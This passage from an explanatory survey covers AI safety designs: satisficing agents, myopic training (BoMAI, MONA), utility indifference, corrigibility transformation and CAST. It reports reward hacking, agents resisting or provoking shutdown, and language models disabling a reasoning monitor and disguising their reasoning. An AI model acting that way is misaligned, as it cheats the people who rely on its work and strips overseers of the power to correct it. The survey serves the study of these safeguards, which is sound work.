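The algorithm allows this in step 2. The agent picks one candidate from all available actions by any rule the designer chooses. It picks the other candidates only to balance the first, then gives the first as much probability as the target allows. In the filter example the split has to be even, because both ranges are as wide as the target. If the component narrowed them to six filters each, it could give its preferred order a probability of up to about 58%. Narrower ranges thus give more freedom now but less later, and Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that spreads this freedom evenly over the task.

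Several criteria could guide the free choice. The agent might prefer actions that keep the total from varying much, or actions close to what people do in similar tasks, which is also the idea behind the quantilizer's base distribution. The most original criterion is *disordering potential*. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, if it tried to or if it broke down. Dima and colleagues define it as the largest possible entropy of the future course of events, and compute it backwards from the end of the task, where it is zero:

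H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)),

where H(s, a) is the average, over the possible next states s′, of −log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′).

If a purchasing component has one decision left, with four possible purchases whose outcomes are certain, its disordering potential is log 4, or about 1.4. If it also held a master password that allowed a thousand different purchases, its disordering potential would be log 1,000, or about 6.9. An agent that tries to keep this number low has a reason not to hold the password, even if it would never misuse the password. Keeping disordering potential low addresses power-seeking more directly than a target range on filters and money can.

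Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising such criteria, because the agent would again be optimising a measure that might be wrong. They suggest drawing each candidate action a with probability proportional to exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(a)), where gⱼ(a) is how badly the action does on criterion j, αⱼ is that criterion's weight, and β sets how strongly the criteria count. They also think random choice itself helps, since a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Turner and Tadepalli's results on satisficers that choose at random give some reason to doubt this. The SatisfIA group also acknowledges that harmful ways of reaching a target may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them, and it added the other criteria for this reason.

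Good criteria are hard to write. The group tried two simple ones, both meant to prevent extreme actions, on an agent that has a week to gather fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. The first was meant to keep the agent's target near the middle of what was feasible, and the second to keep each day's change small. Under the first, the agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rested. Under the second, it did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth and had to harvest the maximum of six on each of the last two. When the group added the criteria together, the agent still harvested six apples on the first day. The group attributed the failures to using criteria that cover only one step ahead. Disordering potential covers all the steps to the end, but the agent needs a world model to compute it.

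### Ranges as assignments for lower-level components

Dima and colleagues suggest in passing that a higher-level planner could select subtasks and give each one to a lower level as an aspiration set. The planner's actions would then be assignments. It would treat the component that receives an assignment as part of its environment, and that component's report as its next observation.

Suppose the city will accept an expected cost between €180 million and €240 million for the desalination plant. The planner could assign €40–50 million to the intake, €100–120 million to the treatment works and €40–50 million to the pipeline, totalling €180–220 million. The intake component would take its range as the starting target and divide it among surveying, design and construction. If it reported a final cost of €56 million, the planner would work out which totals were still feasible and give new ranges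 to the components that had not yet started.

Ranges are convenient for this because expected costs add up even when they depend on one another. A jump in steel prices may affect all three subtasks, but the expected total is still the sum of their expected costs. But the planner needs to know which ranges each component can meet, and to measure every effect one component's work has on another, such as a cheap intake design making the pipeline more expensive.

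The top level may remain a weak point. Dima and colleagues say this arrangement is useful even if the overall goal is to maximise something. Each component would then stay within its range while the planner searched as hard as it could for the highest-scoring combination of assignments. That search could still lead to the land purchases along the shoreline.

Nobody appears to have built such a hierarchy, and the published algorithm has a single level. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the group's posts. The one on complex environments sketches a two-level version as a placeholder for longer posts. As of November 2025, the collection did not include those longer posts.

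### Experiments with learning agents

The algorithm needs a world model before it starts. In earlier experiments, during a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, the group tried to do without one. It adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action.

The first version gave the agent a fixed fraction λ. At each step, the agent aimed for an estimated value that fraction of the way from the value of its worst action to the value of its best. On *multi-armed bandits* (repeated choices among options with noisy payoffs), the average reward rose linearly with λ, so a designer could set λ to get a desired reward. In a boat-racing game, the relationship looked quadratic. In one small constructed example, the average reward was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 1/2 would collect 5, a quarter of the maximum. A designer who doesn't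 know the shape of the curve can't use λ to set a target.

A second version started from the target and rescaled it at each step, much as the later planning algorithm does. It showed promise on bandits but did poorly in more complex settings. Early in training, the agent underestimated the reward its actions would bring, so it chose the most rewarding ones and overshot the target. Later, it learned to compensate by avoiding reward near the end of each run. Its average reward was close to the target, even though it began every run like a maximiser.

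The rescaling version needs more accurate estimates than ordinary Q-learning. An agent that aims for the middle of a range needs accurate estimates of both ends, while a maximiser only needs the best action to have the highest estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Plain subtraction, despite the flaw described above, gave more stable results in these tests because it depends less on exact estimates. In a later variant with separately trained upper and lower estimates, rescaling caught up with subtraction on the bandits and the boat race after a million training steps, but still did badly in a simple empty room.

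The group then switched to planning with a known model, which worked much better. Dima and colleagues are more hopeful about learning than these results suggest. They say preliminary experiments with a single quantity indicate that learning is viable, and leave the rest to future work.

### What a range on the average does not guarantee

The proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, that there are finitely many states, that none of them recurs, and that the world model gives the right probabilities. Recurring states are easy to rule out in a bounded task, since a state that includes the time can't occur twice. A correct model is a much stronger requirement. If the large order in the filter example actually brought 50 filters, the expected stock would be 45.5–54.5, even though the component had followed every step correctly.

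The guarantee also covers only the average. No row of the table ends with 55 to 65 filters, so the component always finishes with too few or too many. It has no alternative with these orders, but the guarantee allows such gambles even when a moderate plan exists. An agent could meet any feasible target by tossing a suitably weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising for the rest of the task. The group gives the example of an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial temperature and randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

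The five plant sites show the same weakness on a smaller scale. A required score of 70 to 80 excludes the closed lagoon and admits only the two best sites, the headland and the harbour mouth. But a lottery that picks the lagoon 70% of the time and the estuary 30% of the time also qualifies, because its expected score is 73.6, even though its true value averages 29.

Designers can reduce this problem by representing an event as a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected total of that quantity is the event's probability. An aspiration set could then require at least a 90% chance of getting a permit and at most a 0.1% chance of a brine spill. For the filters, if designers limited the chance of finishing outside 55–65, the component would find that no plan meets the limit and could report this before ordering anything.

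Such limits don't help with a quantity that nobody thought to measure. If the city sets ranges for cost, capacity and completion date, a plant on the lagoon may satisfy all three. The ranges give an agent no reason to prefer that site, but no reason to avoid it either. SatisfIA presents its approach as a way to reduce the risks of Goodhart's law. The approach does remove the pressure towards extreme values of whatever the designer measures, but it leaves unmeasured harms to the general safety criteria. The group also set aside the case where an agent meets its own range by getting another agent to maximise something.

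A component might also interfere with the measurement. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies small simulated agents rewarded for satisfying three internal needs, a bounded kind of goal that some researchers have proposed as safer than an unlimited one. The agents tampered with the record of their needs instead of solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward than satisfying their needs ever could. These agents were trained to maximise a bounded reward and did not use aspiration sets. Still, a component can reach a target range of 55 to 65 in the filter database as easily by editing the database as by buying filters.

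Heitzig has since turned to a different approach, which aims to make AI safe by having it empower people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that favours actions that increase people's power but does not always choose the highest-scoring one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures power by people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. Both papers return to scoring actions by a quantity where more is better. The 2025 paper lists side effects that target ranges were supposed to make less likely, including that the agent might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuses to let people pause it.

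## Limiting how far ahead a component plans

Another way to weaken a component's incentive to gather power is to limit the period in which it can gain anything. Gathering power usually takes effort or resources now and brings benefits later. A component that gains nothing after a fixed moment has no reason to gather power that would benefit it only after that moment.

Suppose a component drafts permit applications for the desalination plant and receives a score every Friday. On Monday it could spend a day obtaining a password to the permit office's computers, which would lower its score by 1 point this week and raise it by 3 points in each of the next 50 weeks. A component that adds up its scores over the whole project would gain 149 points from the password. A *myopic* component, meaning one trained or designed to care only about results within a short, fixed period, would lose 1 point if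 that period were the current week. But if the password brought in 3 points by this Friday, the myopic component would gain from it too. The period must therefore end before the power a component acquires can improve its score.

A short horizon also removes the incentive to do useful work with delayed benefits. A seabed survey in March may prevent a failure three years later, but a component that counts only March's results has no reason to carry it out. An overseer who expects the survey to matter, such as an engineer, can solve this by rating it highly in March, and the component will do it for the rating. The project can then run for years without any component planning beyond the month. The same idea underlies proposals to delegate work to short-lived copies or to buy it as time-limited services.

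### A sealed room where opening the door ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent designed around a short planning horizon, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.

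The agent maximises only the reward of the current *episode*, which is one session in the room. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator leaves the room. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so taking over the permit office would not raise its score.

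BoMAI learns by keeping a large set of world models and updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode it takes the most probable model and finds the plan with the highest expected reward for that episode. A human mentor instead chooses the actions for the episode with probability min(1, η·IG), where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from a mentor-led episode and η is a constant.

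The results about the agent's ability assume that its initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the true world model and to the mentor's true way of choosing actions. They also require those beliefs to have finite entropy, so that the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of episodes then shrinks towards zero and that the agent's predictions become accurate, both for its own actions and for the mentor's. With probability 1,

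lim inf (V_agent − V_mentor) ≥ 0 as the number of episodes grows,

where V is the expected reward in an episode. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor on whatever task the operator rewards.

Accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because they don't determine what the agent takes its reward to be. In one world model the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in a particular memory cell. The two models predict equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent using the memory-cell model might have an incentive to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell.

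Cohen and colleagues therefore make the initial probability of a model proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. A model in which outside events change the current rewards has to simulate those events as well, which should take more memory. They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the same episode. Their second assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Given both assumptions, and a computer that nobody has tampered with, they prove that

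lim P(from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with benign models) = 1 as β → 0.

The theorem doesn't specify when that episode comes, so the agent might seek power for a long time first. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this argument is informal. To support the assumption about memory, they offer a survey of learning agents on a public leaderboard, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. This supports only the much weaker claim that larger systems take more memory to model. The algorithm is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

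The sealed room doesn't ensure good advice. If the operator asks for a brine outfall design, the agent has a reason to make it convincing, whether or not it would work. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of deception safe to correct by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later session for the best argument against its proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but they argue that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This is a reasonable answer to an open threat, but a city that unknowingly builds a faulty outfall is still harmed, even though the agent gains nothing from the harm.

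### Choosing the action the overseer would rate highest

An operator who rewards a good outfall design is already judging how useful the design will be after the episode. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed basing an agent's decisions entirely on such judgements. His *approval-directed agent* estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

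A post on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, groups this agent with agents that do what the user would tell them to and agents that do what the user would prefer. All of them serve the user's short-term, instrumental preferences. An engineer can have such preferences about a permit form without first working out what would be best for the city over the next century.

Christiano argues that mistakes in this design tend to have mild effects. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly, whereas a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The agent will also make any change to its own design that the overseer would rate highly.

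The ratings need to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under its vehicle, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

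A more serious objection is that an agent searching through enough actions will find some whose descriptions mislead or even manipulate the overseer into approving them. Rating one action at a time leaves less room for persuasion than rating a long sequence. The overseer could also stay ahead of the agent by using AI assistants that improve as the agent does. Christiano also suggests choosing the agent's internal reasoning steps by approval, so that it never looks for errors in the ratings. Critics suspect that the overseer would then just make errors in rating the reasoning steps instead.

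### Training on an immediate result and a forecast

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are needed together and neither is enough alone.

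Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by making actions that lead to high reward more likely. The two methods differ in what they count when the agent takes action aᵢ in situation sᵢ.

| Method | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j = i+1, …, T |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here r is the reward, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. In MONA, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may forecast years ahead, but must do so without observing what the action led to.

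In ordinary RL, a reward at step five reinforces whatever the agent did at step one to make it possible, even if no human understands the connection. MONA removes that link. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation, its immediate reward and the approval it receives. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by fooling the person who rates its current step.

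### Experiments with code, loans and a camera

The first experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Gemini wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second language model rated whether they were valid and correct, ignoring how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length.

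After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used a real sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models received less training reward but did better on independent, high-quality tests.

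In the second experiment, the same language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

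Ordinary RL exceeded that score in five runs while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data marked for acceptance, than for English ones. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect them.

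The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. An agent that looked one step ahead and received accurate approval did the intended task. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

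They repeated this comparison with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated rates from their released data and then tried using a program that learned from examples what to approve. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability of hacking. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the intended task |
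|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath suggests longer training might bring back either the missing ability or the hacking. Most of these runs used only one random seed.

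Using exact approval favored MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that already did the task as intended. The overseer of a difficult project would not have such a policy. But they also used MONA to train an agent that started from a policy that always hacked, and the agent stopped hacking. The method can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already found, as well as make the agent less likely to find one.

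"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" also describes an abandoned fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude across auctions and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary RL agents sometimes tried to collude but never did so consistently, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

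A trivial test can be correct, so Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, why MONA would not reward trivial tests as highly as thorough ones in the coding experiment. Lindner replied that MONA creates no pressure towards trivial tests, and that the model rating the tests probably rated more thorough ones slightly higher. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Filan worried that if ratings don't distinguish a normal first step from preparation for a hack, the outcome depends on what the model tends to try first. Lindner expects human raters to find preparations for a hack odd enough to rate them slightly lower.

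### When approval depends on outcomes

Checking a forecast against what happened can restore the incentive that MONA removes, even though it is the obvious way to improve the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the decision-maker and used the reward from its decision as approval, instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Training was still myopic, but the approval for the first step now included information about the later reward.

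They order the ways of constructing approval from most to least restrictive. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer judges how useful the action seems if the agent continues the work. The overseer might also consult a prediction market, but traders could notice the hints about nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning why. In the least restrictive version, the overseer carries out the rest of the task, observes the final reward and gives it to the agent as approval, which is equivalent to ordinary RL.

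Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is also optimal for ordinary RL. They present this as proof that a myopic agent can perform well, but it also means that MONA can learn the same bad behavior as ordinary RL. In Camera Dropbox, the best policy for the flawed reward is to block the camera, so training on a perfect forecast of that reward would lead the agent to block it. The forecast has to reflect what the overseer wants, and flawed past rewards are a poor source for that.

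The same problem could arise in the permit office. Suppose the city trains a rating program on records of which past applications succeeded, and applications that followed a private dinner with an official succeeded more often. The program would rate dinner invitations highly, even if every engineer in the city would have objected to them.

### Long-term planning inside a myopically trained model

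A model may still plan ahead after myopic training. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might carry out multi-step hacks that its training never encouraged, for example because of a "character" acquired elsewhere in its development. Lindner describes the method as mainly a remedy for bad behaviour that training rewards. That doesn't cover a model that starts with a bad goal but behaves well during training.

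BoMAI avoids this problem by definition because its algorithm explicitly maximises the reward of one episode, whereas a neural network trained with MONA contains no such formula. Removing the hack from the grid-world agent is encouraging, but that agent hacked openly in training and was not concealing a plan to use later.

Filan also put to Lindner an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer who approves an action imagines what will follow, and the agent can exploit this. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and the overseer rates its first paragraph. The overseer pictures the finished book and likes it, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The paragraph then earns a high rating as the first step of a long plan, even though the system was trained to optimise only one step ahead.

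Farquhar and colleagues concede that agents may manipulate their raters, and that no theorem rules out long hacks. An agent could stumble on the first stage of a hack because that stage also earns a high immediate reward. They argue that stumbling on a hack this way is much less dangerous than a training process that searches for such hacks. Lindner adds that an agent has fewer ways to deceive its overseer in one step than in ten, and less chance to move into situations that people don't understand.

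### How far performance can exceed the overseer's foresight

An agent that earns approval only for actions whose value the overseer can foresee will miss good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like Move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant.

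The agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would earn after the agent's step, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert in every situation. Suppose an engineer would normally finish with a design worth 60 points, but would reach 70 if the agent took an unfamiliar first step. The agent takes that step and can look for a similar improvement at the next one. It will miss a design worth 95 if that design needs three unfamiliar steps in a row and the engineer would abandon it after the first.

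A longer horizon would let the agent find more of these plans and more hacks. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the horizon could safely be longer when the hack was harder. A designer who doesn't know how hard the easiest hack is would have to guess conservatively.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback in order to use only strategies that people understand. In 2025 they advised developers to improve monitoring first and not to train their current systems with MONA, because those systems were weak enough for people to notice and correct most hacks. They expect MONA to become more worthwhile as systems become more capable. They also warn that ordinary RL against an imperfect monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor, and compare this to breeding bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic.

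MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, so the length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm by itself. This may be hard on a construction project, where signing a 25-year supply contract takes a single step.

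## Components and subgoals that accept correction

If a component can do serious harm in a single step, its overseers may have to stop it or change its goal halfway through the job. They can count on being able to do so only if the component gains nothing by preventing them.

### Compensating an agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose makers don't fully trust its motives. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing its motive to take control by making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the general aim as joining two goals with a switch that the AI wants to preserve but has no desire to block or trigger.

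Soares and colleagues study this with an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. If they don't press it, the agent is scored on its normal goal. If they do, it receives a fixed score for shutting down, and the difficulty is choosing that score.

Suppose a component supervises excavation for the desalination plant, and finishing the work is worth 100 points (all these numbers are invented). There is a 20% chance that the inspectors will press the button. The component could give up 2 points' worth of work either to mislead them, which would lower that chance to 5%, or to frighten them, which would raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are as follows.

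| Score for shutting down | Work honestly | Mislead the inspectors | Frighten the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.0 | 95.6 | 54.8 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| 150 | 110.0 | 100.6 | 144.8 |

The component hides problems if its score for being shut down is too low, and alarms the inspectors, perhaps by doing real damage, if that score is too high. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever such manipulation is possible, a low enough shutdown score produces the first failure and a high enough one produces the second. In this example, honest work scores highest when the shutdown score is between about 87.3 and 100.3, and this range shrinks as manipulation gets easier.

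A designer rarely knows the right number in advance, so utility indifference has the agent calculate it. Let U_N be the normal score and U_S the shutdown score. For each first action a, the agent adds this compensation to the shutdown score:

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The expected score of an action a is now E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so the probability of a press doesn't affect it. The agent therefore evaluates every action as if nobody were going to press the button.

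Several defects follow from this. If a digger cuts the button's cable, the agent has no reason to repair it, although Soares and colleagues list such repairs among the conditions for corrigibility. The agent also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, so it may leave a ten-tonne pipe hanging from a crane. The excavators in the earlier example that ignore the stop signal are another case of the same neglect.

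The formula can even bring back the agent's incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose the pumps pass their test half the time, and the project is worth 100 points if they pass and nothing if they fail, for an average of 50. If the agent persuades the inspectors to press the button whenever the pumps fail, the cases without a press average 100. A designer can avoid this by using the score the agent would get if the button had no effect, instead of the average over cases in which nobody presses it, but the agent would still neglect the cable and the pipe.

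People often suggest making the agent uncertain about its goal instead, so that it treats a shutdown order as information about that goal. Hudson points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to serve the human's interests. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

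### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025; published at ICML 2026) rebuilds an agent's existing goal so that the agent gains nothing by resisting an update. An update here is any change to the goal, including shutdown, made through a channel that the agent's designers have designated. The construction has four steps.

1. The agent gets a free way to refuse updates. Every action a now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any update sent during the action, and a₁, which accepts it.
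2. The agent predicts the total reward that would follow under its original goal if it took a₀ in its current situation s. This prediction is Q(s, a₀).
3. The new reward for the action is that prediction, whether or not the agent refuses, plus a fixed bonus δ for accepting: R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ.
4. The agent cares only about the reward for its current choice, and receives it after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

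Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour to the button reduces that reward by 2, and the tile sends a request half the time.

| Route | Updates | Original goal | New goal (δ = 1) |
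|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 11 |
| Via the button | Refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Via the button | Accept | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers removed the option to refuse, it would go and press the button, since 8 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The button is worthless to it because it could refuse, even though it never does. The bonus gives it no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives. An agent rewarded for actually shutting down could gain by walking back over the tile until a request came.

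Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making it immune to updates would never change which actions are best. Hudson's construction provably turns any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself into a corrigible one. Until someone requests an update, an agent with the new goal achieves the original goal as well as an agent that still pursues the original. No other corrigible goal can do better. The agent also lets its overseers interrupt it in the middle of an action.

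These theorems assume that an action has the same results whichever of the two goals the agent has. This may not hold if people treat an agent differently when they know it is correctable, though Hudson expects this to help the correctable one. The theorems also require blocking an update to have at least a small downside for the agent, because the new goal gives it no reason to avoid a way of blocking that has none.

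Like MONA, the method rewards each step using a forecast, but the forecast is the agent's own prediction of its original reward instead of an overseer's judgement. An agent that would have chosen the closed lagoon therefore still chooses it, but no longer resists when someone tells it to build elsewhere. Hudson acknowledges that such an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks for a correction.

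Hudson leaves two other requirements to the original goal, namely keeping people informed enough to request a shutdown and making sure that a shutdown does no harm. This may be harder than it sounds, because the prediction assumes that the agent refuses updates, so a penalty for dropping a pipe during a shutdown would hardly affect the prediction. The original goal would have to reward being ready for a shutdown, for example by penalising every minute that a load hangs unsupported.

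An extension covers agents that the first agent creates. It penalises every action that would create an uncorrectable agent, and lets the first agent refuse updates for itself and all its descendants. Hudson assumes the designer already has a list of actions to penalise, and suggests that for now the list might include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

### Results in grid worlds and with language models

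In Hudson's first experiment, small neural network agents had to reach a goal square past two tiles that each shut the agent down 90% of the time. One tile was a designated channel, and the agent was supposed to disable only the other one. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method.

With both tiles active, the agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of about 90% because the signal came only 90% of the time. Ordinary agents did so in 6% of runs, and adding a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that had no way to refuse never accepted a shutdown in this setting, and in 63% of runs they pressed the button that disabled the designated tile. When no designated signal could arrive, the transformed agents reached the goal every time.

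The second experiment tested a change of goal instead of a shutdown. An agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, but if it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe ones. Ordinary agents refused the update. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, and where fruit was plentiful, they also picked about a third fewer ripe fruits. In that environment, a large reward for updating worked nearly as well as the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted an update 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the agents with the large reward.

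In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, and told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and blocked the code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. The models could switch off the monitor by writing one line to a settings file. They did this 73% of the time when their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and 1% of the time under the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to about 0.1%. The models still cheated about 90% of the time, as the theory predicts, because the transformation does not change the original goal.

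This last result is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because Hudson described the new reward in the prompt instead of training the models on it. The prompt told them to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it. A model that follows instructions will leave the monitor on even if the theory behind the instruction is wrong. Hudson expects training to produce more robust behaviour, but has tested trained agents only in the grid worlds.

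### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would give the agent no other goal that could compete with correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe a language model whose only objective is to empower a designated person, its *principal*, to guide, correct and control it. If told to maximise a company's profits, the model would ask over what period and by what methods, and would make sure that the principal could change or cancel the objective at any time. It would carry out ordinary tasks because ignoring the principal's instructions would reduce the principal's power over it.

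Harms warns in *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposal, that training corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. A component also trained to cut carbon emissions, for instance, has a reason to resist an engineer who orders it to run a diesel generator.

Potham and Harms illustrate the goal with short stories for use in training. A model that finds a refrigerator door open should close it, since spoiled food can't be restored, and then tell the principal. If the principal orders it to throw away everything in the pantry, it should not donate the unexpired cans to a food bank, because that would serve some aim other than the principal's control. By the same standard, a model that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust has failed. To prevent abuse, they want certification for principals, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal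 orders. Those limits would have to be imposed from outside the model, because making them ends in themselves for the model would give it a second goal.

They propose training models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to test whether deference persists as ability grows. They report no results. According to the notes to Wilbin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal.

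A mathematical definition has also proved difficult. Harms tried to define the principal's power as a difference between two averages. The first measured how well things would go by the values that the principal's actions expressed, even if those were not the principal's real values. The second, which he subtracted, measured how well things would go when actions and values matched. But in normal life people's actions usually match their values, so an agent could raise its score by making those cases go as badly as possible. Harms withdrew the formula and noted that none of the researchers who read it had spotted the problem. Potham and Harms had planned to use a formal measure of corrigibility as a training reward, so an error of this kind could have affected how a model was trained.

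### Whether imperfect corrigibility corrects itself

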